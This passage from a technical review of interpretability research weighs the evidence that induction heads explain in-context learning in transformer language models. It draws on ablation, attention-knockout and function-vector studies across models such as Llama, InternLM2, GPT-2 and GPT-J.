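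The timing evidence makes it very likely that induction heads and token-loss difference are connected in some way in large models, but it does not show that the heads account for most of the difference. Later researchers ran a stronger test by changing the training so that the phase change disappeared.

### Why small and large models score almost the same

Token-loss difference hardly varies with model size, because large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. Comparing the last of the 8,192 tokens with various earlier positions gives a similar result. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models need less information from the context because they already contain more information about the world. At around the 100th token, small models gain slightly more per token, perhaps because they are still picking up easy information that large models already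 have.

This has at least two interpretations, with different implications for the hypothesis. One is that context provides information that no amount of general knowledge could replace. A model can't predict in advance that a story is about a family called Dursley, but once the name has appeared, a small model can copy it about as well as a large one. If most of the gain after the 50th token comes from information of this kind, we would expect the same copying mechanism in every model to produce a constant score.

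The other interpretation is that the same gain is harder to achieve in a large model. In the earlier example, a reduction of 0.4 nats was 14% of the small model's loss of 2.9 nats but 17% of the large model's 2.3. The large model already predicts the easy tokens well, so it may need more sophisticated mechanisms to reduce its loss by another 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues recognised both possibilities but could not explain why, on the second, the large model's greater ability would so exactly offset the greater difficulty.

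The score alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, so it is weak evidence that small and large models work in the same way, even though the argument from continuity relies partly on this similarity. The score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and it misses much of what improves with size, including the gains in few-shot accuracy that Brown and colleagues found. It is therefore a poor guide to what the larger model has learned to do with its context.

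The same problem arises within a single training run. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling after the phase change, so keeping the difference constant may require new mechanisms as training goes on. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

### What happens after the phase change

Later studies found that the induction heads themselves change a good deal during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters, and counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the right token was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other token. Of all the heads in either the first set to form or the final set, only about a third were in both. In one model, this ratio fell from more than 150 to 3 or less for the two strongest early heads.

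The sets contained only a few heads, so one or two changes made a large difference to the overlap. In another model, no early head dropped out and the low overlap came entirely from later additions. The replacements were also induction heads, so the turnover does not show that the mechanism changed. Tigges and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a task in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual heads changed roles during training, but the overall method stayed the same. However, Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads start as induction heads and later produce function vectors, which suggests a change in mechanism.

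Few-shot accuracy develops on a different schedule. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, objected that a fall in loss shows that context helps but not what the model has learned from it. They trained a model with roughly a billion parameters, saved a snapshot about every 0.8 billion tokens, and distinguished three levels of in-context learning:

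- Loss reduction: later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones. This improved from the very beginning of training.
- Format compliance: the model gives an answer of the right type, whether or not it is correct. This emerged at about 1.6 billion tokens.
- Pattern discovery: the model gives the correct answer. This emerged at about 4 billion tokens.

The tasks used labelled pairs such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", where the label depends on whether the fruit or the month comes first. Any number counted as a correctly formatted answer. A head that copies what followed earlier colons would produce a 0 or a 1, but often the wrong one. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish the examples labelled 0 from those labelled 1.

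Ren and colleagues saw loss reduction start early, while Olsson and colleagues saw an abrupt jump. The results may differ because the two groups measured different things. Ren and colleagues compared the loss on later tokens with the average over the first 50, while Olsson and colleagues' token-loss difference starts at the 50th. Models already gain from the first 50 tokens before the phase change, so a measure that includes them should rise earlier and more gradually.

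The results for few-shot accuracy are more of a problem for the hypothesis. Accuracy on the harder tasks started to improve only at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off at around 40 billion. In Olsson and colleagues' models, token-loss difference had stopped rising by about 5 billion. The models and their training settings differ, so the exact token counts matter less than the order. But few-shot accuracy evidently kept improving long after the early stage in which induction heads usually form.

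Ren and colleagues also found that some heads' copying scores began to fall at about the time pattern discovery emerged. They suggested that copying helps reduce loss and match the format but can produce wrong answers once a task requires more than copying. This evidence is again a correlation in time from a single model, and a copying score does not show whether a head also does prefix matching. But the decline fits their finding that another type of head, which promotes related words instead of copying, mostly emerged around the same time as pattern discovery.

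## Evidence from heads in large models that do more than copy

The 2022 hypothesis depends on induction heads doing more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues gave examples from their largest model, with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have since described several more kinds of "induction head". It is less clear that these are the same heads that copy random tokens, or that all of them do induction.

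### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head fits the definition. When a text repeated the opening of *Harry Potter*, the head raised the probability of names such as "Dursley" and then of whole repeated sentences.

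Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head the same text in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in the earlier version that matched the meaning of the word that should come next. Its attention moved steadily through the earlier sentence, with jumps where the languages differ in word order or in the number of tokens per word. The head did not always directly raise the probability of the right translation, but it helped on balance. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further.

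The test of the template-matching head used generated lines of two words followed by a number. Each line followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and the number identified the template. After "January bird:", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which has the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions. If the templates were equally common, a head that matched only the colon would spread its attention over all the earlier labels, and about a quarter of it would go to correct ones.

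These examples show that a head which copies random tokens can also do other things. But Olsson and colleagues picked them by hand from a model with 1,600 heads, and called them anecdotal. They mentioned seeing many induction heads that translate, but gave no count. Without ablations on this model, the examples don't show how much its translation depends on such heads.

### How the circuit could match meanings

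Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models compare abstract features rather than exact tokens. Earlier layers would have written these features into the vectors. If a text contains "The cat sleeps" and then a French version that has reached "Le chat", such a head could match "chat" to "cat" and attend to the next word, "sleeps", which would help the model predict "dort".

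1. Early layers write the meaning of each word into its position, so "cat" and "chat" have similar vectors.
2. A previous-token head copies the meaning of "cat" into the position of "sleeps".
3. At "chat", the induction head's query matches the key at "sleeps", because the word before "sleeps" has the same meaning as "chat".
4. The head writes the meaning of "sleeps" into the current position, and later layers turn it into the French word, "dort".

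A simple version of the attention score would be

score(i → j) = a × (same token) + b × (same meaning)

where each bracket is 1 if the token at position i and the token just before position j match in that respect, and 0 if they don't. With a = 1 and b = 3, a repeated word scores 4, a translation 3 and an unrelated word 0. After the softmax, their attention weights are in the ratio 55 to 20 to 1, so the head prefers exact repeats but will use a translation if there is no repeat.

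This could explain why one head does both jobs. Even with a = 0, the head would attend to the right place in a repeated random sequence, because identical tokens have the same meaning. Literal copying would then be a special case of a more general operation, much as translating English into English is copying. Olsson and colleagues also considered that a head might copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and work more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. They could not check either explanation in the weights, so the extended circuit remained a guess.

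### Matching longer sequences

The smallest extension of the basic circuit matches several tokens instead of one, as in the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such heads, which they call n-gram heads, in transformers they trained on strings from artificial languages. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a new language, generated by a random machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The model had to infer the language from the prompt.

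In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they could give each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, so after "A B C … A B" it attended to "C". It did not selectively attend to tokens that came from the same hidden state of the machine, which would have been a more abstract match.

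Small models seem to learn longer matches in stages. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that attention-only models trained on sequences where each token depends on the previous two went through long plateaus and sudden improvements as they moved from counting single tokens to using pairs and then triples.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested whether n-gram matching helps with ordinary text. They built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and compared these with models of equal size without them. In a standard transformer, the heads lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 16.96 to 15.82, a reduction in loss of about 0.07 nats per token. In another type of model, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity by 0.11, while a mixture of heads that matched one, two or three tokens lowered it by 0.41.

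Longer matches therefore help predict ordinary text, but the improvement suggests that models of this size had not fully learned to make them on their own. N-gram heads clearly do induction, but they don't explain translation because they still match exact tokens.

### Promoting related words

Ren and colleagues describe a different kind of head, which they call a semantic induction head. When such a head attends to "pen", it might raise the probability of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. They looked for these heads in InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 384 heads, using 1,000 scientific abstracts with labelled relations between terms.

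Their score, the relation index, applies when both words of a related pair have already appeared and a head attends mainly to one of them. It measures how much of the head's total boost to earlier words goes to the other word in the pair. For example, if that other word is "writing", and the head raises the probabilities of earlier words by a total of 0.10, with 0.03 of this going to "writing", the index is 0.3. For links between verbs and their subjects or objects, the best heads scored close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 when the second word was chosen arbitrarily. For each of seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", about 5 to 15 heads scored noticeably higher than the rest.

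This test does not require a head to find an earlier match for the current token or to promote what followed that match. A head could score well by storing associations between words, without using the order of the text. The name "semantic induction head" is therefore a loose analogy. The only evidence linking these heads to in-context learning is the coincidence in timing described earlier.

### Copying whole words

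In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) pointed out that token-by-token copying is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. They looked for heads that copy a whole word at once in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

One of their examples is "waxwing", which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. The researchers ran the model on this prompt and on a version with a different first half. They then took one head's output from the first run, at the position just before "w" would appear again, and inserted it into the other run. If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head had probably carried the whole word and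 not just its first token. For comparison, they scored every head on copying the next token of a random sequence.

The top heads on the two scores overlapped little, and the scores did not correlate across heads. The token-copying heads attended to the next token, as expected, while the concept induction heads attended to the end of the next word. A few heads did some of both. For example, the third-best token-copying head in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words.

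Ablation also separated the two groups. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token-copying heads had the opposite effect. Without 32 of them, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The results were similar in the other Llama model and OLMo-2, but less clear in Pythia. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so token-copying heads may help translate those.

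Feucht and colleagues then tested what the concept heads carry. They took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". This is good evidence that the heads carry meaning separately from language, which is close to the fourth step in the "cat" example.

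### Copying roles in a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied an even more abstract task in Llama3-70B. Each prompt has two examples of a rule and an unfinished third, such as "cat dog cat, red hat red, sun map". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "sun". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "map". The model answered 95% of these prompts correctly, even though the words are arbitrary and it can't rely on associations between them.

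The researchers propose that three groups of heads do this in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark the last word of each example as an A or a B. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend to these words and predict that an A comes next. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that corresponds to A in the unfinished example, which is "sun".

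To find the symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues paired prompts that had the same last word in each example but followed different rules, such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". They moved one head's output at the end of the prompt from one run to the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the other rule. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads to reduce the probability as much.

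The heads' effects on this task correlated at only 0.13 with their prefix-matching scores, but at 0.82 with their FV scores, which identify heads that represent the demonstrated task. Symbolic induction heads therefore seem to be largely the same as FV heads. Their outputs also kept some information about the particular words, so the A and B are only approximately abstract.

Small models can solve the same task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on it from scratch, using the settings of the smallest GPT-2. These models developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector. For one of the rules, they then rotated the vector to move the right word into the part that determines the output.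 Even networks without attention showed the same signs of representing the rule. Success on the task is therefore weak evidence for any particular kind of head.

### Whether these are the same heads

In the Llama models, most of the heads that matter for translation or ABA rules are not the ones that copy random tokens. This doesn't contradict the 2022 examples. Suppose that 30 of a model's heads copy random tokens and 60 carry the meanings of words, including 3 that do both. Researchers who search the 30 copying heads will find 3 that translate, while those who start from the 60 will find that 57 don't copy random tokens. Olsson and colleagues started from the copying heads. That method can show that versatile heads exist, but not that they account for most of a model's performance on these tasks.

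The low overlap is also limited evidence. A correlation of 0.13 across all heads is compatible with a few heads doing both jobs, so Yang and colleagues went slightly too far in calling the two sets disjoint. The random-token test is also biased against concept heads, because random tokens rarely form words and so give these heads little to copy. A concept head could therefore fail the test even if it used the same kind of circuit as a token-copying head.

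The two kinds of head may also be related through training. In OLMo-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, although this was less clear in Pythia. But concept heads don't seem to need many strong token copiers to develop first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model in a way that rewarded copying much less. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 under ordinary training, but concept heads still developed.

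### How widely to define induction

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it refers to circuits with "the same or similar mechanism", not necessarily the same heads, and that concept and symbolic heads might qualify. Feucht and colleagues present concept heads as an example of how models might use induction in a general way. If large models did most of their in-context learning with variations on one circuit, that would be an important discovery even if each variation had its own heads.

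The word "similar" can cover almost anything. Yang and colleagues use "induction" for "predicting the next token based on in-context transition probabilities", whatever the method. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), also counts "deduction heads", which help a model trace a path up a tree, as a variant of induction heads. Any system that learns from examples has to find relevant earlier cases and use what went with them. If that is all induction means, the claim that induction explains in-context learning is nearly true by definition, and we learn little from it about what happens inside the model.

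Researchers found the symbolic heads by looking for heads that affect answers on the ABA task, so it is unsurprising that the task depends on them. Calling them induction heads afterwards adds no evidence that induction explains the task. The random-token test avoids this problem because it identifies heads independently of the abilities they are supposed to explain.

A checkable version of the hypothesis would settle three things in advance:

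- Which heads count. This could be a minimum score on repeated random tokens. For abstract heads, it would have to be a stated rule for what counts as a match and what the head should then promote.
- What the mechanism is. The head's keys should depend on information that an earlier head brought forward from the preceding item. If researchers replaced the meaning of "cat" with that of "dog" in what the earlier head wrote at "sleeps", the later head should stop attending there from "chat".
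- How much the heads explain. To account for the majority of in-context learning, removing them should eliminate more than half of the token-loss difference, or of the few-shot accuracy gained from the examples. Removing the same number of other heads should do much less.

The evidence for concept and symbolic heads comes mainly from their attention patterns and the effects of their outputs, which do not establish where their keys come from. These heads may therefore perform a broader kind of induction, but this has not been confirmed. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning is easier to test if only heads that copy random tokens count as induction heads, and results from the Llama models already make that narrower claim doubtful for translation and abstract rules.

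## Evidence from switching off induction heads in large models

The most direct way to test the hypothesis in a large model is to remove its induction heads and measure how much in-context learning remains. Olsson and colleagues did this only in small models because of the compute needed to remove every head separately. The number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33, where N is the number of parameters, and the compute for each test grows as N. The total compute therefore grows roughly as N^1.33, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters takes about 10,000 times as much compute to test.

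For the 1,600 heads in their largest model, the same tests would have meant processing about 8 billion tokens for each snapshot.

Later researchers tested only fully trained models and removed heads in groups. Removing ten heads together takes no more computation than removing one, but researchers need a way to choose the ten.

### Which heads a large model can do without

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They estimated the importance of each head h from gradients instead of removing heads one by one:

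importance(h) = average of |Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the head's output, L is the loss on the correct answer, and ∂L/∂Aₕ is how fast the loss changes as the output changes. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. For example, if the output is the single number 2 and the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit the output increases, the head's importance is 0.2. One forward and backward pass through the model gives estimates for all the heads, but they are accurate only if the loss changes roughly in proportion to the output.

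Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. They tested the model on 14 question-answering and reasoning tasks, with zero, one and five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP layers without much loss of accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and about 10% when it had examples.

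To compare the important heads with induction heads, they added up the prefix-matching scores of all the heads and tracked how much of the total remained as they removed heads, starting with the least important. Much of the total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. If importance were unrelated to prefix matching, removing 20% of the heads would have removed about 20% of the total. The least important heads therefore do little prefix matching. Prefix-matching scores were also generally higher among heads that were important when the prompt contained examples than among those that were important when it didn't. Copying distinguished important heads less clearly, since many unimportant heads also copy.

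This shows an overlap, but Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group. The importance score also covers anything a head contributes to the answer, including contributions unrelated to the examples. Between the 40% and 70% steps, the prefix-matching total fell steeply while average accuracy stayed about the same. The model could apparently lose much of its prefix matching without getting much worse at these tasks, although the total includes many weak scores and the strongest induction heads may have remained.

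### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads as a group from Llama-3-8B and from InternLM2-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2.

The control experiment removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If three of the induction heads were in layer 24, the control also removed three heads from layer 24. Without this matching, induction heads might look important only because they are in important layers.

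The models had to label short sequences after seeing labelled examples. In the letter-repetition task, "Foo" stood for sequences like "P L P L" and "Bar" for random letters like "D Y P A". In the word-pair task, "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal, such as "mango monkey", and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. A harder version mixed these categories and used four labels. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing, so nearly all their accuracy above chance came from the examples.

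The table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent, with ten examples for the two-label tasks and twenty for the four-label task.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
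| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Induction heads matter more than random heads in both Llama and InternLM2. Guessing would score 50% on letter repetition, so the examples raised the intact Llama model's score by 41.3 points. Removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 77%, to 9.7 points, while removing random heads cut it by 13%. In InternLM2, the gain fell by 39% and 3%, respectively.

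The evidence is less clear on whether induction heads account for most of the gain. With the top 3% removed, Llama lost more than half of its gain on all three tasks in the table. InternLM2 lost more than half only on the four-label task, and just 14% on two-label word pairs. More examples also partly made up for the missing heads. Without its top 1%, Llama lost about a third of its gain on two-label word pairs with five examples, but only 6% with ten.

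Literal matching would not be enough to solve the word-pair task. If the query was "mango shark", the researchers left out examples such as "mango monkey", so the model could not find the right label by looking for an earlier "mango". Performance still depended on heads that the researchers had chosen for their behaviour on random tokens. This is better evidence than a few hand-picked examples that literal copying heads contribute to looser matching.

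### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Models can often do these without examples, so the researchers measured how much the examples helped:

benefit = ten-shot accuracy − zero-shot accuracy

On SUBJ, a task of judging whether a sentence expresses an opinion, Llama scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered ten-shot accuracy to 60.7% and reduced the benefit to 8.0 points, while removing random heads left a benefit of 19.5 points. Zero-shot accuracy hardly changed when the induction heads were removed, which suggests that they help the model use the examples and not just understand the sentence.

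Some results are less informative. On SST-2, the film-review task, the benefit fell by 113%, but it had been only 2.2 points. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing a random 1% of Llama's heads raised the benefit from 1.8 to 5.2 points, but only because ten-shot accuracy fell slightly while zero-shot accuracy fell more.

Changing the labels gives a better comparison. With "Positive" and "Negative" as labels, removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama's ten-shot accuracy on SST-2 only from 94.6% to 92.5%. With "Foo" and "Bar", the same removal lowered it from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. The model can rely on what it learned in training when the labels are familiar, but it has to learn from the examples what arbitrary labels mean, and this is where the induction heads matter most.

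The same experiment had little effect on InternLM2's accuracy on SST-2, which fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. But on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy with arbitrary labels fell from 80.1% to 61.7%. Switching off random heads instead lowered it to 77.7%.

All these tasks are extractive, since the labels appear in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to abstractive tasks.

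### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head stops everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout to test whether the induction pattern itself mattered. Attention knockout prevents a head from attending to chosen positions but leaves the rest of the head working. The method sets the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to one. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first position changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

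The researchers chose which positions to block after looking at what the heads attended to. In one word-pair prompt, Llama's highest-scoring induction head attended from "ape", the last part of "grape", to words that had followed earlier fruits. From the final colon, it attended mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. The knockout therefore stopped each token from attending to anything that had directly followed a token of the same kind. For word pairs, the kinds were word categories, labels, line breaks and colons. Letter sequences used the same kinds except word categories.

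In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered ten-shot accuracy on letter repetition to 65.3%, nearly as low as the 59.7% from removing the heads. On two-label word pairs, blocking it in the top 3% lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 30.0 for removal. The pattern therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of what these heads contribute.

In InternLM2, blocking the induction pattern often did more harm than removing the heads by mean ablation. Accuracy on letter repetition fell to 61.2% when the pattern was blocked in the top 3% of heads, but only to 72.5% when those heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads depend on this pattern to work properly. But a blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it may pass misleading information to later layers, which could do more harm than removing it. Blocking an equal number of arbitrary positions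 in the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

The knockout also can't show how a head finds the positions it attends to. Blocking attention from colons to earlier labels would disable any head that reads those labels, whether or not it finds them by induction.

### Copying and backup heads

Even literal copying, the task that defines induction heads, does not depend on a few heads in a simple way. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had the models reproduce a final list. They measured how often a model, after recalling one letter, recalled the next letter in the list.

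For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, this figure was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 when the top 50 induction heads were removed, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads from outside the top 300 were removed. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, it was still 0.91 with 25 induction heads removed, but fell to zero with 50 removed.

The results were uneven, however. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 100 random heads brought the figure to zero. With so many heads removed, the loss of induction is hard to distinguish from general damage.

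Removing random heads is not always a neutral comparison either. In another test, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gave a probability of about 4% to the word that had followed it the first time. Removing 100 induction heads lowered this to 1.4%, but removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%, possibly because some non-induction heads normally suppress copying.

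Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, examined how copying is distributed across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model had an average loss of 12.61 nats per token on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so copying reduced its loss by 12.40 nats per token. Removing the five heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 60.8% of this reduction, while removing five random heads eliminated about 0.5%.

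Wang then used the weights to find groups of heads that were well placed to read each other's outputs. One group of 30 included all five induction heads, and removing the whole group destroyed 94.7% of the gain. It also included a previous-token head whose output fed strongly into the keys of all five. The simple account of the circuit suggests that removing this head should stop most copying, but the effects were very different:

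| Heads removed | Copying gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| The previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The 24 other non-induction heads in the group | 13.5% |
| All 25 of these heads | 72.9% |

The previous-token head and the other 24 heads seem to back each other up. Either can perform most of their shared function when the other is missing, so removing only one would not show how much the model depends on that function.

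Removing the top five heads eliminated 60.8% of the copying gain in GPT-2 small, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In Pythia-2.8B, it eliminated 41.3%. The larger GPT-2 models may have stronger backups, or they may have more than five important induction heads. The result for GPT-2 small is ambiguous in the same way, because it measures the effect of losing five particular heads, and others in the group could also be doing induction less strongly.

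### How far ablation can support the hypothesis

These percentages can't be read as shares of the performance, because the effects of removing different heads need not sum to 100%. If a task needs one head to find the right example and another to turn it into an answer, removing either brings accuracy down to chance, so each appears to be responsible for 100% of the performance. If instead either head is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so neither appears to be responsible for any of it. Wang's results contain both patterns. The five induction heads and the other 25 heads in the group had effects of 60.8% and 72.9%, which sum to well over 100%, while the 25 had much larger effects together than separately.

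A large effect from removing heads shows that the model depends on them, but other heads may be just as necessary. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that whether induction heads are the only process involved "can not in principle be tested by a targeted ablation or blocking experiment".

Removing a head also removes any other function it has. A head that copies random tokens might also help represent the task, and few-shot accuracy could depend on this second function. Attention knockout makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Yin and Steinhardt later tried to separate the two functions by leaving intact the heads that ranked highly for both.

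None of these four studies measured token-loss difference, so they leave open how much of it comes from induction heads in a large model.

The random controls are also a fairly weak comparison. If Llama-3-8B resembles OPT-66B, it could lose about 70% of its heads with little effect on average accuracy, so only about three of ten randomly chosen heads would be important. If switching off induction heads does more damage than switching off a random sample, that shows they matter more than typical heads. To show that they matter more than other specialised heads, researchers would have to compare them with another group that they had independent reasons to consider important.

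## Evidence from extracting and inserting task representations

In the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early:", the right answer is "late". As with the capital cities, the model cannot copy the answer from earlier in the prompt, because it does not appear there, and copying the meaning of the last word would only give "early" again. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, and then apply this to "early".

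Todd and colleagues proposed that models do few-shot learning with a function vector, which represents the demonstrated task. A few attention heads write it at the end of the prompt, and later layers use it to produce the answer. This has become the main alternative to the induction-head explanation.

### Finding the heads

Todd and colleagues began with a rough test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. They averaged the hidden state (the vector a transformer keeps at each position) at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the hidden state of a prompt with one word and no examples, the model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The hidden state at the last position evidently contained a representation of the task, so they looked for the heads that put it there.

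1. They ran the model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten correct examples, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They made new prompts in which they shuffled the answers, such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Lima, Peru: Athens, Egypt:". These prompts no longer show which answer belongs to which input.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt but replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
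4. They repeated this for every head and averaged the results over prompts and tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt call the result the FV score, and calculate it from 37 tasks with 100 prompts each:

FV score of head a = average of [P(y | p̃, a := ā) − P(y | p̃)]

Here p̃ is a shuffled prompt, y is the right answer to its query, and ā is the head's average output on correct prompts for the same task.

Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.04 after the shuffled prompt above. If restoring head A's usual output raises this to 0.12, the head's effect is 0.08. If restoring head B's usual output instead lowers it to 0.03, that head's effect is −0.01. If head A also has an effect of 0.02 on an antonym prompt, its average effect over the two prompts is 0.05. This would be a high score, since the highest is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

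No single head restores much of the task, so Todd and colleagues added the top heads' averages together:

function vector for a task = Σ ā, over the heads with the highest FV scores

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" builds a task vector from the outputs of 10 attention heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2 model. It tests the vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

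Researchers choose FV heads, like symbolic induction heads, for their effect on few-shot tasks, so we should expect those tasks to depend on them. The method is informative because the vectors also work in other settings. For example, Todd and colleagues chose the heads using only abstractive tasks, but vectors built from the same heads helped GPT-J with extractive tasks, such as picking the animal from a list of objects.

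### Inserting the vector

Todd and colleagues tested five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on more than 40 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six of these tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
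| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. With the vector alone, Llama 2 answered 83.8% of those queries correctly.

On 34 further tasks, the vectors brought accuracy without examples to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the largest Llama 2. In GPT-J, however, they had little effect on naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms or judging the sentiment of a sentence.

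The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with Amsterdam when the capital-city vector was added. These prompts contain no examples for an induction head to match, so the vector must contain enough information to start the task by itself.

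### More than a list of likely answers

The capital-city vector appears to do more than make a class of words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted it directly into token probabilities, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then constructed another vector that gave almost the same probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Without examples, GPT-J's accuracy on capitals was 83.2% with the original vector and 29.0% with the substitute. The gap was much smaller on antonyms, at 48.2% and 39.6%, so how much a vector contains beyond its token probabilities seems to vary by task.

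The vector's effect also depends on the query. When the query was "Syria", adding the capital-city vector raised the log probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 (multiplying its probability by about 134) and that of "London" by only 2.2 (a factor of about 9). A vector that simply made all capital cities more likely would not favour the right one so strongly.

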